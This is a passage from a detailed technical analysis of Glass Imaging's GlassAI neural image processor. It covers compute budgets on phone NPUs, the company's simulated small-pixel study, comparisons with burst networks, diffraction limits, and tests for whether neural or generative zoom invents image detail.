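| Photo, 200 megapixels | 200 | 180 trillion | 3.6 s |
| One frame of 4K video | 8.3 | 7.5 trillion | 0.15 s |
| One second of 4K video at 30 frames | 249 | 224 trillion | 4.5 s |

The 100 TOPS figure may be too high. Blackwood puts the previous NPU at 40 to 45 TOPS. Qualcomm's brief gives no TOPS number for the new one but describes it as 37% faster, which would bring it to between 55 and 62 TOPS. The 100 TOPS figure may count operations on numbers with fewer bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such chips, warns that vendors measure TOPS under different conditions and that the figures show only rough classes of performance.

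Even at 55 TOPS, processing a 12.5-megapixel photo would take at least 0.4 seconds. Bishop's claim that a photo takes less than a second is therefore realistic for recent phones, but the owner would have to wait for a 200-megapixel photo or let the phone finish it in the background.

Glass Imaging's 2023 network was probably smaller than the 2026 one. Attar told PetaPixel in 2023 that it processed a 12-megapixel photo in about half a second on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, faster than Apple's own processing. While it ran, the phone showed a low-quality version of the picture, and the owner could keep shooting. According to the survey, Apple's Neural Engine has run at roughly 35 TOPS since that year. At that speed, the 2026 network would need at least 0.62 seconds, even without any delays.

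### From photos on stage to live video

Glass Imaging showed a larger network in October 2024 at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii, using a Qualcomm reference phone, a working model built for developers. The phone had the new Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, and Qualcomm (2024) advertised the chip's NPU as 45% faster and 45% more power-efficient than the previous one. The phone captured a burst of RAW frames, and a network trained for its camera turned them into a finished picture.

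The company ran the demonstration live on stage and compared the results, which PetaPixel called remarkable, with photos from an ordinary iPhone 16 Pro Max. The event showed that GlassAI could run on hardware similar to that in phones about to go on sale. Attar said that the new chip could run much larger networks "instantly". The comparison was a poor test of how much the software improved the picture, because the two phones had different lenses and sensors. It would have been fairer to process the same RAW frames with each phone's software.

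Glass Imaging next developed a RAW video system, which it declared ready for production on 26 January 2026. The system runs on the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, and its earlier live demonstration used another Qualcomm reference device. A video accompanying the announcement is labelled 4K at 30 frames a second. In one comparison, the company said that a camera with 2x optical zoom and GlassAI recovered more detail than a 3x camera without GlassAI.

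At 30 frames a second, the chip has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. The network that Li and colleagues describe in their 2026 study would need at least 150 milliseconds, even at 100 TOPS. It would need 224 trillion multiply-adds for each second of video, about eight times what the chip can do in that time at 55 TOPS. The video system must therefore use a different network, probably a smaller one or one that does most of its processing at a lower resolution.

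The computation could be reduced by using fewer channels or processing the video at a lower resolution. The computation in a convolutional layer grows with the square of the number of channels, so cutting the channels from 128 to 43 would reduce it to about a ninth. One second of 4K video would then need about 25 trillion multiply-adds, half the chip's maximum at 100 TOPS. Keeping all 128 channels but processing the video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and enlarging it afterwards would take 56 trillion, slightly more than the maximum. A smaller network is less able to separate detail from noise, so the measurements that Li and colleagues report for still pictures may not apply to video.

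Processing one frame at a time also avoids the work of aligning and merging several. But it loses the noise reduction that a burst provides, and fine texture can flicker if the network handles noise differently from one frame to the next. Glass Imaging says its video is more consistent over time than conventionally processed video, and released a handheld clip to demonstrate this.

Heat is another constraint. An NPU can work at full speed for half a second to process a photo, but a phone recording video for ten minutes has to shed heat continuously or slow down. Rao said the system runs without "excessive battery drain", but the announcement doesn't give its power consumption or maximum recording time. Qualcomm's brief lists the chip's own AI noise reduction at the same 4K and 30 frames a second, although the chip can record 4K video at 120 frames a second.

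## What did the company's own study of small pixels find?

Li and colleagues published their study in June 2026, about three months before the Wall Street Journal reported the sale. They asked whether a telephoto camera still benefits from smaller pixels when its lens already limits detail. They concluded that a neural ISP can get past this "telephoto physics wall", where extra pixels otherwise add little detail. The neural ISP had a large lead at every pixel size. The results give weaker support to another claim the company has made, that a conventional ISP gains almost nothing from smaller pixels.

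### Five versions of one camera

The study used only simulated cameras, with pixel pitches of 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35 µm. Sensor size and focal length stayed the same, so every camera had the same field of view, and the one with the smallest pixels had 4.6 times as many pixels as the one with the largest.

Shrinking the pixels alone would also have worsened noise and diffraction, so any change in picture quality could have had several causes. To avoid this, Li and colleagues lowered the F-number in proportion to the pixel pitch, from F/3.55 to F/1.66. This kept the ratio of F-number to pitch, which sets both the light per pixel and the width of the diffraction spot in pixels, at about 4.7. In green light, the spot was just over six pixels wide in every camera. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 35 decibels (dB), or 56 to 1, the level that shot noise alone would give at about 3,200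 photons per pixel.

The cameras then differed only in how densely their pixels sampled the scene and how strong their lens aberrations were. The team described the lens by its wavefront, the shape of the light wave as it leaves the glass. A perfect lens produces part of a sphere that closes in on one point, and departures from that sphere describe all the aberrations. The team fitted the wavefront to measurements of a real phone camera and adjusted it by hand to resemble a modern folded telephoto lens. All five cameras used this wavefront, cut off at the edge of each camera's aperture. The opening at F/1.66 is 2.1 times as wide as at F/3.55, so it lets in much more of the badly focused light from the rim.

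They calculated PSFs from the wavefront at 51 wavelengths, applied a Hex Bayer mosaic and added noise. They trained a network for each camera on more than 11,000 simulated pairs and tested it on 159 images. The traditional ISP in the comparison filled in each missing colour with a weighted average of the nearest readings (bilinear demosaicing) and did not use PSFs to correct blur.

### Results with matched apertures

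For MTF50, the team passed images of sine-wave stripes through each simulated camera and measured how much contrast survived. For ordinary pictures they used LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel can be misleading. Shifting a photo of grass by one pixel changes nearly every value, for instance, but a viewer would see no difference. LPIPS instead feeds both pictures into a neural network and compares its internal responses:

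LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average over positions of Σ w_c × (a_c − b_c)²

Here a_c and b_c are the responses of feature c to the two pictures, and w_c is that feature's weight. A score of 0 means that the network responds identically to both pictures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) describes calibrating such features on a large set of human judgements of similarity. The features matched those judgements much better than older measures did.

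| Measure | ISP | 0.75 µm, F/3.55 | 0.35 µm, F/1.66 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTF50, vertical | Neural | 477 | 745 | +56% |
| MTF50, vertical | Traditional | 159 | 248 | +56% |
| MTF50, horizontal | Neural | about 480 | 603 | +25% |
| MTF50, horizontal | Traditional | about 160 | about 240 | +50% |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | Neural | 0.244 | 0.151 | −38% |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | Traditional | 0.356 | 0.321 | −10% |

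The neural ISP did much better than the traditional ISP at every pixel size. At 0.55 µm, close to the pixel size in current 200-megapixel phones, its LPIPS score was 0.204, compared with 0.347 for the traditional ISP (lower is better).

Shivansh Rao told PetaPixel that, in the study, neural restoration improved MTF50 "by over 50%" as the pixels shrank, while a traditional ISP "largely stalled". The neural figure is correct for vertical detail. The claim about the traditional ISP is wrong if it also refers to MTF50, because that ISP improved by the same 56% vertically and by twice as much as neural restoration horizontally. Most of its vertical gain came between 0.55 and 0.35 µm, where MTF50 rose from 175 to 248 cycles per millimetre, after starting at 159 at 0.75 µm.

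The neural ISP's lead in vertical resolution grew from 318 to 497 cycles per millimetre, but the ratio stayed at three to one. The horizontal ratio fell from about 3 to 2.5. Li and colleagues' headline figure, a 2.5- to 3-fold improvement in resolution at 0.35 µm, is therefore accurate, but the network also had a threefold advantage with the largest pixels.

"Largely stalled" is a fair description of the traditional ISP's LPIPS results. Its score barely changed, from 0.356 at 0.75 µm to 0.349 at 0.45 µm, and improved noticeably only at the smallest pitch. The gap between the two pipelines widened from 0.112 to 0.170. Rao's sentence seems to combine the neural ISP's gain on one measure with the traditional ISP's result on another.

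The neural ISP's MTF50 could not have grown much faster because, with the largest pixels, the network was already working close to the limit of the optics. A perfect lens at F/3.55 passes no green detail finer than about 512 cycles per millimetre. At 477 cycles per millimetre, it keeps only about 2% of the contrast in green light and 13% in blue, and the network restored the contrast to 50%. At F/1.66 the limit is about 1,095 cycles per millimetre, and the network reached 68% of it vertically and 55% horizontally. The wider aperture let through more fine detail, but stronger aberrations made that detail harder to restore.

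Both pipelines also resolved less detail per pixel. With 4.6 times as many pixels, the neural ISP resolved about twice as much detail and the traditional one 2.3 times as much. These figures come from multiplying the horizontal and vertical gains.

MTF50 can be misleading for processed pictures, because software can raise it by exaggerating edges. *Correcting Misleading Image Quality Measurements* (2020) recommends always reporting overshoot, the halo that sharpening leaves beside an edge, alongside any single sharpness figure. The test pattern also matters when software treats different kinds of content differently. According to *Validation of Modulation Transfer Functions and Noise Power Spectra from Natural Scenes* (2019), sine waves respond less to sharpening than edges do and describe the limiting resolution of such systems well, which supports Li and colleagues' choice of pattern. But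 a network can probably restore regular stripes more easily than fur or leaves, because it can combine evidence from many repeats. The threefold lead may therefore be smaller on irregular texture, though the LPIPS results on ordinary images leave little doubt that a lead exists.

### Smaller pixels behind the same lens

A phone maker may want to replace the sensor and keep the lens. Li and colleagues tested this by fixing the aperture at F/2.6 for all five pitches:

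| Pixel pitch | Diffraction spot | Neural LPIPS | Traditional LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 µm | 4.7 pixels | 0.249 | 0.380 |
| 0.65 µm | 5.4 pixels | 0.222 | 0.356 |
| 0.55 µm | 6.3 pixels | 0.202 | 0.347 |
| 0.45 µm | 7.8 pixels | 0.188 | 0.351 |
| 0.35 µm | 10 pixels | 0.168 | 0.374 |

The results at the narrower aperture are the study's best evidence that shrinking pixels eventually stops helping a traditional ISP. The traditional ISP's score improved as pixels shrank to 0.55 µm, then worsened until it was almost back where it started. The neural ISP's score improved with every reduction in pixel size. At 0.35 µm it was 0.168, only slightly worse than the 0.151 it reached with the wider F/1.66 aperture (lower is better).

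The traditional ISP's results look better on a second measure, MS-SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. The ISP's score rose from 0.857 to 0.885 over the same range, where 1 means a perfect match, so smaller pixels still helped somewhat.

It is also unclear how much noise these pictures contained. According to the study's text, the signal-to-noise ratio falls when the same light is divided among more pixels, as it would in a real camera. If a 0.55 µm pixel has a ratio of 35 dB, a 0.35 µm pixel behind the same lens should have about 31 dB. But the table of results lists 35 dB for the whole test. If the team did hold the noise constant, the test shows that the network can handle diffraction, but not that it can also handle the smaller amount of light each pixel would receive.

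### Ten frames in dim light

The low-light test used only the most challenging camera, with 0.35 µm pixels at F/1.66. Each frame had a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, similar to a photo taken in a dark room or at twilight. At that ratio, the noise is 18% as strong as the signal, which corresponds to about 32 photons per pixel. The team processed single frames and bursts of ten.

They also tested two burst networks from academic researchers. *Burstormer* (Dudhane, Zamir and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to compare with one another. It has separately trained versions for enlarging pictures, removing noise and brightening dark scenes. *BurstM* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that estimates how far each part of the scene has moved between frames, then merges the frames into a picture enlarged two, three or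 four times.

| Method | PSNR | LPIPS | MTF50, horizontal | MTF50, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, one frame | 25.5 dB | 0.482 | 206 | 199 |
| Traditional, ten frames | 26.0 dB | 0.414 | 193 | 198 |
| Neural, one frame | 29.9 dB | 0.225 | 509 | 655 |
| Neural, ten frames | 30.9 dB | 0.171 | 621 | 688 |
| Burstormer, off the shelf | 24.5 dB | 0.645 | 222 | 238 |
| Burstormer, new front end | 27.0 dB | 0.368 | 275 | 285 |
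| BurstM, off the shelf | 25.3 dB | 0.437 | 217 | 245 |
| BurstM, new front end | 26.3 dB | 0.374 | 241 | 254 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures pixel-by-pixel error. Each additional 3 dB means roughly half the mean squared error.

Merging ten frames made the traditional ISP's pictures less noisy but no sharper, and its horizontal MTF50 fell slightly. Li and colleagues conclude that blur limits the traditional ISP at this pixel size, and that reducing noise does not remove blur. This fits the Wiener filter described earlier, where less noise leads to more detail only if the software uses the improvement to restore contrast.

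The neural ISP did use it. Its horizontal MTF50 rose by 22% and its vertical MTF50 by 5%, which brought them close to its results from one frame in bright light (603 and 745), with the horizontal result slightly better. The ten dim frames together hold only a tenth as much light as one bright frame, but small shifts between them may have helped by giving the network extra colour measurements. The bright frame still scored better on LPIPS, at 0.151 compared with 0.171.

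### Were Burstormer and BurstM given a fair chance?

Used off the shelf, neither network was likely to do well. Both were trained for ordinary Bayer sensors, so Li and colleagues had to convert the Hex Bayer data first, using bilinear demosaicing for Burstormer and rearranging the readings into a Bayer layout for BurstM. Both academic teams describe synthetic bursts with movement, reduced resolution and noise, but no simulated lens aberrations. Burstormer had a worse LPIPS score than the traditional ISP did with a single frame.

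Li and colleagues then replaced the fixed conversion with a small trainable one. It gathers each eight-by-eight block of the mosaic into 64 channels, applies three convolutional layers and rearranges the result into the format the old network expects. They trained only this front end, on the same data as the neural ISP, and left the rest of each network unchanged. Burstormer improved by 2.5 dB and BurstM by 1 dB, but they still trailed the neural ISP by 3.9 and 4.6 dB, respectively.

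The team stopped there to isolate the effect of giving each network suitable input. They conclude that GlassAI's advantage comes from training on a particular camera, not from a larger network. They are right about network size, because BurstM has three times as many parameters and did worse. But more than 90% of each competing network had never been trained on the blur it was supposed to remove, so the test can't show how well either design would perform with the same training.

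A separate study by Samsung researchers, *LatentBurst* (Baek, Duong and colleagues, 2026), suggests that full retraining makes a big difference. The researchers retrained both networks on simulated Hex Bayer bursts with blur and noise. Burstormer finished 1.3 dB behind the best network in the comparison, and BurstM finished 2 dB behind. Their mean squared errors were about 35% and 60% higher than the winner's, whereas in Li and colleagues' test they were 2.5 and 2.9 times GlassAI's. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Baek and colleagues used four frames, different blur and a task that included doubling the resolution. They were also promoting their own network, which won.

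If a fully retrained Burstormer matched GlassAI, that would support the company's case for camera-specific training, but it would also mean that competitors with similar measurements could get similar pictures from a published design. GlassAI would still need less computation, at 1.1 trillion multiply-adds per megapixel compared with 15.5 trillion for Burstormer. BurstM needs 47 trillion, or about 2.9 trillion after allowing for its internal enlargement.

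### How strong was the traditional ISP?

Bilinear demosaicing is a weak baseline for a Hex Bayer sensor, where the nearest red reading can be several pixels away. Li and colleagues' baseline also omits remosaicing, the conversion to an ordinary Bayer pattern. *Examining Joint Demosaicing and Denoising for Single-, Quad-, and Nona-Bayer Patterns* (2025) describes this step as common for sensors with two-by-two and three-by-three colour blocks.

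Learned demosaicing would be an even tougher comparison. In *An Extensible and Lightweight Unified Architecture for Demosaicing Pixel-bin Image Sensors*, Kumar and Yenneti (2026) agree that traditional methods fail on sensors with large colour blocks. Their network handles four kinds of mosaic, including Hex Bayer, and processed a 648-by-648-pixel patch in 41 milliseconds on a Qualcomm phone chip. At that rate, a 12.5-megapixel photo would take about 1.2 seconds. A phone maker could put a network like this in front of an otherwise conventional ISP.

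Better demosaicing would reduce false colours and probably raise the traditional ISP's MTF50, but the lens would still blur the picture. Even a perfect lens at F/1.66 has an MTF50 of only about 440 cycles per millimetre before sharpening, and the simulated lens was far from perfect. Better demosaicing alone therefore seems unlikely to bring the traditional ISP's MTF50 near the neural ISP's 603 and 745.

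Adding a conventional deblurring step that uses the PSF would probably not have helped much, judging by an independent comparison of 24 methods for correcting lens blur. In *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on images blurred by 120 simulated lenses. Wiener's filter, a conventional method, came last with a PSNR of 19.6 dB, while a good convolutional network reached 27.8. The researchers attribute the weakness of conventional methods partly to their sensitivity to noise. The PSF did help a trained network. Of two transformers with the same basic structure, the one that also received the PSF scored 28.1 dB and the other 27.2. The tests used full-colour images, so they don't show how these methods perform on Hex Bayer data, but they support Li and colleagues' view that learned correction is much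 better than conventional methods.

The study doesn't compare GlassAI with a chain of separate networks for demosaicing, noise and blur, each trained on the same camera. That would have been the most informative comparison, because it would test the company's main technical argument that separate stages lose information a single network can keep. GlassAI differs from the baseline in three ways at once: it is trained, its training includes the lens's blur, and it does all the restoration in one network. The published results therefore don't show how close a chain of trained networks would come to GlassAI.

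### From the simulator to a real camera

The same simulator produced the training pairs and the test images, so each network was tested on exactly the blur and noise it had trained on. The traditional ISP was not trained, so it did not benefit from this match. In a real phone, the network depends on laboratory measurements. Errors in those measurements, like the manufacturing errors described earlier, matter most where the correction is strongest.

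Baek and colleagues had this problem with a real 200-megapixel sensor. Their network, trained on synthetic bursts, produced artefacts in areas of fine detail until they trained it further on real photos. Simulating a lens accurately enough for tiny pixels is also hard. Qian and colleagues checked their simulator against Zemax and found that spot sizes differed by only 1 µm on average. That is accurate enough for most cameras, but at a pitch of 0.35 µm, 1 µm is nearly three pixels wide.

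Li and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. They assume that smaller pixels convert light to charge as efficiently as larger ones. They add noise of one fixed strength, whereas shot noise varies with brightness. They leave out diffraction at each pixel's opening and light leakage between neighbouring pixels, because modelling these would require details of the sensor's structure.

The last omission favours small pixels. A pixel 0.35 µm wide is narrower than the shortest wavelength of light in the simulation, 0.42 µm. In MVPro Media's *beyond the pixel why imaging is shifting to intelligent systems*, Joren Hoet of the sensor-technology company eyeo compared current designs to fitting "a one-micron photon into a half-micron pixel". Eyeo has its own alternative to sell, but his objection is reasonable. If colours leak between pixels, the network has to separate them in addition to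 correcting the lens, and the study doesn't show how well it would do so.

The team also simplified the simulation by not redesigning the lens for each aperture. A real designer working at F/1.66 would reduce some of the aberrations, so the simulation makes the smallest pixels look worse than they need to, and the team uses this to defend its result. The team expects a better lens to narrow the absolute gap between the two ISPs modestly. The effect on the traditional ISP could be larger, since it has no other protection from aberrations, but nobody has published the comparison.

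Size may be a bigger obstacle than aberrations. Li and colleagues argue that a camera with a wider aperture should still fit in the phone because the focal length and the length of the lens don't change, but they don't discuss the lens's width. The Xiaomi 15 Ultra's telephoto camera has a true focal length of about 26.5 mm, which requires an opening 10 mm across at F/2.6. At F/1.66 the opening would be 16 mm across, more than the 5 to 15 mm that Attar's patent gives as an example of a phone's thickness. A phone maker could use a smaller sensor with a shorter lens, or an aperture that isn't round, as in Glass Imaging's own hardware designs. Otherwise, the fixed F/2.6 results are the more realistic guide to what smaller pixels would bring.

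## Does GlassAI recover detail or invent it?

Glass Imaging has repeatedly said that GlassAI doesn't hallucinate, meaning it doesn't add realistic details that were never in the scene. PetaPixel quoted Bishop in 2024 as promising "no hallucinatory effects". News of the company's May 2025 funding round, quoted by steve.blog (2025), described GlassAI's pictures as "true to life with no hallucinations". In 2026 Rao told PetaPixel that the network recovers "genuine detail the optics actually captured".

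The founders were more careful when they spoke to CXOTalk in 2025. Attar pointed out that every colour photo involves some guessing, because demosaicing fills in missing colours. He thought the amount of guessing mattered. He wouldn't call software generative if it replaced a few pixels here and there and removed some noise, but he would if it filled a 100-by-100-pixel block with a flower. He called the range in between "totally a gray area" and said that Glass Imaging tries to be as little generative as possible.

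Attar's example was distant text on a box, photographed with the 5x telephoto camera of an iPhone 16 Pro Max. Apple's software and GlassAI had processed the same RAW data, so this is a fair comparison of the software. In Apple's version the letters broke up into odd shapes, which Attar called hallucinations four to ten pixels across. He said GlassAI's guesses covered only one or two pixels. He admitted its letters were "a little bit blurry and smudgy", but said it had not invented any lines. However, he judged the letters by what English text normally looks like, not against a close-up of the box.

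The size of a guess is also an imperfect guide to its harm. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows a number plate on which generative zoom turned an R into an A and an M into an N, and made an 8 look like a B. On an old dot-matrix display with characters five dots wide and seven tall, 8 and B differ in only three dots, no two of which touch. Software could therefore turn one into the other even if it never guessed more than one pixel at a time.

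### What the lens leaves behind

Software can recover a detail only if the lens passed some of it. It can strengthen a pattern that blur has weakened, but it can't recover the finest patterns, because diffraction removes them completely.

Light arriving from two points in the aperture overlaps on the sensor and forms stripes, which get finer as the two points move apart. All the detail in an image is a sum of such stripes. The finest come from opposite rims of the aperture, and their spacing is the wavelength multiplied by the F-number. No lens can put a finer pattern on the sensor, so:

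limit = 1 / (wavelength × F-number)

For green light with a wavelength of 550 nm (0.00055 mm), this gives the limits mentioned earlier, 1 / (0.00055 × 3.55) ≈ 512 cycles per millimetre at F/3.55 and about 1,095 at F/1.66.

Two scenes that differ only in detail beyond the limit produce the same RAW data, apart from noise. Any such detail in the finished picture comes from what the network learned from other photographs. Rao told PetaPixel that the information in tiny pixels "isn't lost, just hard to recover", which is true only up to this limit.

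Below the limit, contrast falls gradually. If s is the fineness of a pattern divided by the limit, a perfect lens passes this fraction of its contrast:

contrast = (2/π) × (arccos s − s√(1 − s²))

Applying the formula to the horizontal MTF50 values that Li and colleagues report for the neural ISP gives:

| F-number | Horizontal MTF50 | Red (620 nm) | Green (550 nm) | Blue (450 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
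| 3.55 | 482 | 0% | 2% | 13% |
| 2.60 | 552 | 4% | 11% | 24% |
| 1.66 | 603 | 26% | 34% | 45% |

The finished picture has 50% contrast at these points, so at F/3.55 the network has to strengthen the green pattern about 30 times and the blue one four times. Wavelengths above 584 nm carry none of the pattern, so red pixels record almost none of it. If the test stripes were grey, the network could detect them in the blue and green pixels and add them to the red, but it would have almost no data from which to recover red and black stripes of the same fineness.

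The result at F/1.66 is much further from the diffraction limit. Aberrations would reduce contrast below that of a perfect lens and can cancel some coarser patterns entirely. Even so, diffraction doesn't rule out any of the reported MTF50 values. It is harder to tell whether a network that restores stripes this well can do the same for hair or cloth.

### Why stripes may flatter a network

Because stripes repeat, a network can combine many pixels to measure them despite noise, and a rough calculation shows how much this helps. In the study's bright-light test, the noise in each pixel was about 1.8% of the signal. At F/3.55, stripes at 482 cycles per millimetre reach the green pixels with a contrast of 1.7% at best, so in any one pixel they are about as strong as the noise. But the network uses an area at least 150 pixels across, which contains about 11,000 green pixels. Combining them all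 could determine the strength of a regular pattern to within about a seventieth of its value. A single hair as wide as one stripe would cross far fewer pixels, and its position and direction would also be unknown.

A trained network could go further and turn weak evidence of stripes into strong, clean stripes. That would be correct in a test with stripes, but in a photo of loosely woven cloth it could produce a regular weave that wasn't there.

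MTF50 can't rule out invented detail, because the theory behind it assumes a linear system, one whose response to two patterns together is the sum of its responses to each. Any scene is a sum of striped patterns, so a linear camera's response to stripes predicts how it will reproduce any scene. Neural networks aren't linear, so the choice of test pattern matters. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), by Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a similar limit in medical imaging, where measurements on discs, wires and bar patterns don't reveal whether a network will hallucinate in images of patients.

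Sharpness scores can be very misleading, even for ordinary phones. *Correcting Misleading Image Quality Measurements* compares an iPhone 5 with an unnamed "Phone B" on a chart of randomly overlapping discs. Phone B sharpened the edges heavily and wiped out fine detail in the smoother areas. Its picture looked far worse, but its sharpness score (MTF50) was 0.329 cycles per pixel, only 10% below the iPhone's 0.364.

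### Two ways to handle uncertainty

When the RAW data fit several possible scenes, the network's training affects which picture it produces. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and engineers train the network to minimise squared error. An answer of 0.5 always gives an error of 0.25, while an answer of 0 or 1 gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The network therefore learns to produce grey, and across a whole picture this causes blur. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a study of software that enlarges pictures, calls this "regression to the mean". A generative model instead produces one of the possible scenes, so its picture is sharp but may be wrong.

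GlassAI's pictures in the CXOTalk interview look more like the work of a network that averages possible details than one that generates new ones. Besides the smudgy letters, the founders showed a towel on a distant balcony, which the host said had a "plasticky" look. Bishop replied that the zoom was so extreme that the sensor hadn't recorded any texture, so the network had corrected only the edges. The average of many possible towel textures is a smooth surface, which can look like plastic. A generative model could have added convincing loops of cotton.

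The company's study contains similar evidence. Li and colleagues say they trained the network not to add features beyond the detectable signal in a single RAW frame. In dim light, the network's single-frame pictures lost some sharpness and became smoother. At the finest patterns, contrast fell more steeply in the network's output than in the simply demosaiced picture. Software that freely invented detail would have been less likely to lose sharpness, so these results indirectly support the company.

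Li and colleagues don't specify the exact training objective. They mention only "standard supervised image-restoration objectives", which could refer to squared error or to something that rewards a realistic appearance. Masud and colleagues warn that objectives of the second kind, including LPIPS, often introduce false content. The weight GlassAI's training gave to each would be better evidence of the risk than the company's general assurances.

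Researchers also disagree about whether a plasticky towel is a hallucination. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, include the loss of real detail in their definition, and Kc and colleagues count the removal of true structures. *Hallucination Score* treats blur caused by uncertainty as much less serious than false detail. By that standard, "no hallucinations" may be close to true of GlassAI, but the towel contradicts it if lost detail counts.

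Taken literally, the phrase overstates what this kind of software can do. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) proved that software can wrongly transfer a detail into a picture only if that detail is almost invisible in the measurements. They also proved that some small errors of this kind are unavoidable for two broad groups of methods: those whose answer barely changes when the noise changes, and those that fit the measurements and settle on a narrow range of answers.

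False detail of this kind also has a maximum size, which depends on the camera, its noise and the range of possible scenes, provided the software's pictures are realistic and fit the measurements. For a single photo, the comparable limit is the greatest difference between any two realistic scenes that fit its RAW data. Iagaru and colleagues present algorithms for estimating this limit and test them on medical scans and satellite images. Glass Imaging already measures each camera's blur and noise, so it could estimate the limit for a phone, and others could check a claim that no false detail exceeds it.

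### Generative zoom on other phones

Google took the opposite approach with the Pixel 10 Pro in 2025. Its Pro Res Zoom, now called Pro Zoom, reaches 100x with a diffusion model, a generative network that produces pictures by removing noise. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says the model uses the few shapes and colours available and fills in "the rest of the missing information". *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced that the Pixel 11 Pro would extend the range to 120x. The basic Pixel 11 lacks Pro Zoom and has a 30x digital zoom instead, which Android Authority (2026) considered a loss for "people who don't mind generative imagery".

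Attar's yardstick clearly separates the two approaches. Zooming from the Pixel 11 Pro's 5x telephoto view to 120x leaves a twenty-fourth of the frame's width and height, or about 83,000 pixels on a 48-megapixel sensor. If the finished photo has 12 megapixels, the phone has to produce 144 pixels for every one it measured. But a 4x crop from a 200-megapixel sensor has one measured value for every pixel in the picture.

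Diffusion models can produce very convincing images that are wrong. Android Authority shows eight versions of one face from the same diffusion software, with small differences in the eyes, eyebrows, hairline and bone structure. In *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos*, a Tom's Guide reviewer compared a Pixel 10 Pro XL's picture of the Moon with one from a telescope and found that many craters looked convincing but weren't entirely accurate. PhoneArena reports that a user complained the zoom had produced text unrelated to the original. Vinod had made the same criticism in 2024, telling PetaPixel that diffusion models create meaningless shapes resembling letters.

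Older zoom methods are less likely to invent detail. Google's Super Res Zoom, like Glass Imaging's burst processing, gets its extra detail from slightly shifted frames.

A phone with GlassAI could still invent detail if its maker added a generative step afterwards. Attar told CXOTalk that such effects complement the company's work and benefit from starting with an accurate picture. Masud and colleagues, most of them at Samsung, propose a safeguard for phones that use generative effects. The phone would store about 180 kilobytes of extra data with each photo, which software could use to approximately reconstruct the picture as it was before the generative step.

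### Measuring false detail

The usual quality scores are poor at finding hallucinations. Ryou and colleagues asked 200 people to rate 540 pictures from six generative enlargement methods, comparing each with the original. They then calculated how closely various automatic measures matched the human rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
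|---|---|
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.01 |
| LPIPS | 0.08 |
| PSNR | 0.16 |
| Direct rating by an AI model | 0.50 |
| VHA | 0.62 |

VHA, the researchers' own method, has an AI model write questions and answers about details in the original and processed pictures, such as the text on a sign or the texture of a wall. It then checks how strongly each picture supports each answer. An answer supported only by the original suggests that detail was lost or altered, while one supported only by the processed picture suggests that detail was invented.

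Li and colleagues rely on PSNR, LPIPS and a metric related to SSIM, so their scores are weak evidence about hallucination specifically. But Ryou and colleagues tested only generative methods that enlarged pictures fourfold in each direction. LPIPS could be more informative about a network that mostly leaves uncertain areas blurred.

Kc and colleagues' method may suit cameras better, because it works on small patches and doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. It splits a patch of the processed picture and the same patch of a trusted reference into patterns of different fineness. At each fineness it calculates:

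correlation = Σ(F₁ × F₂*) / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ describe the strength and position of the patterns in the two patches. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which makes the result depend on whether the patterns line up. The correlation is 1 if they do and close to 0 if the processed patch has equally strong patterns in unrelated places. MTF50 measures only the contrast of the stripes, so a high MTF50 with a low correlation on real texture would suggest that GlassAI invented detail.

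Comparing small patches matters because false details are often small, and a good average over the whole picture can hide them. In one example from Kc and colleagues, a network turned a single loop of bowel into two, and the error became clear only when the image was compared with the reference scan.

### Tests that would settle the question

The simplest test would use a pattern too fine for the lens to resolve. At F/2.6, a lens cannot resolve detail finer than about 960 cycles per millimetre, even in violet light at the edge of the visible range. With a telephoto lens like the Xiaomi 15 Ultra's, lines 0.19 mm wide on a sheet of paper 10 metres away would exceed that limit, at about 1,000 cycles per millimetre on the sensor. They should appear as flat grey, so any weave or stripes in the finished picture would be false.

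To test detail below the limit, Attar suggested photographing a business card on a wall, then checking the text up close or with a much better camera. Random characters would be better than a name and address, because a viewer can't fill them in from context. Testers could move the card farther away and count how many characters are right, unreadable, or clear but wrong. If the software only recovers detail, characters should go from right to unreadable as the distance grows. Clear but wrong characters would be evidence of invention, especially if the RAW data didn't make them more likely than other characters.

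In 2024, PetaPixel staff watched Glass Imaging photograph its headquarters with a drone and process the RAW file, so the picture could not have been prepared in advance. PetaPixel judged details such as wrinkles and bumps on the roof to be real, but its article mentions no close-up photo for comparison.

Tests of text recovery also need to include unfamiliar scripts. Li and colleagues' network made Latin, Chinese and similar characters legible at every pixel size they simulated. The network processes areas at least 150 pixels wide, enough to cover several letters, so it could have learned what common letters look like. Testers could invent symbols with the same stroke widths and spacing as Latin letters. If the network restored real letters much more accurately than the invented symbols, it would be relying partly on learned letter shapes.

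Irregular textures would show whether the results with stripes carry over to ordinary scenes. A "dead leaves" chart, made of overlapping discs of random size and brightness, resembles natural texture more closely than stripes do, and Imatest, a maker of camera-testing software, describes it as more representative of typical images. Even this chart has weaknesses, as Phone B showed. Engineers can also train a network to score better on this kind of test, which is the subject of *Hybrid Training of Denoising Networks to Improve the Texture Acutance* (2024). Testers should therefore include real gravel, fur and fabric that the company has not seen, with close-up photos as references.

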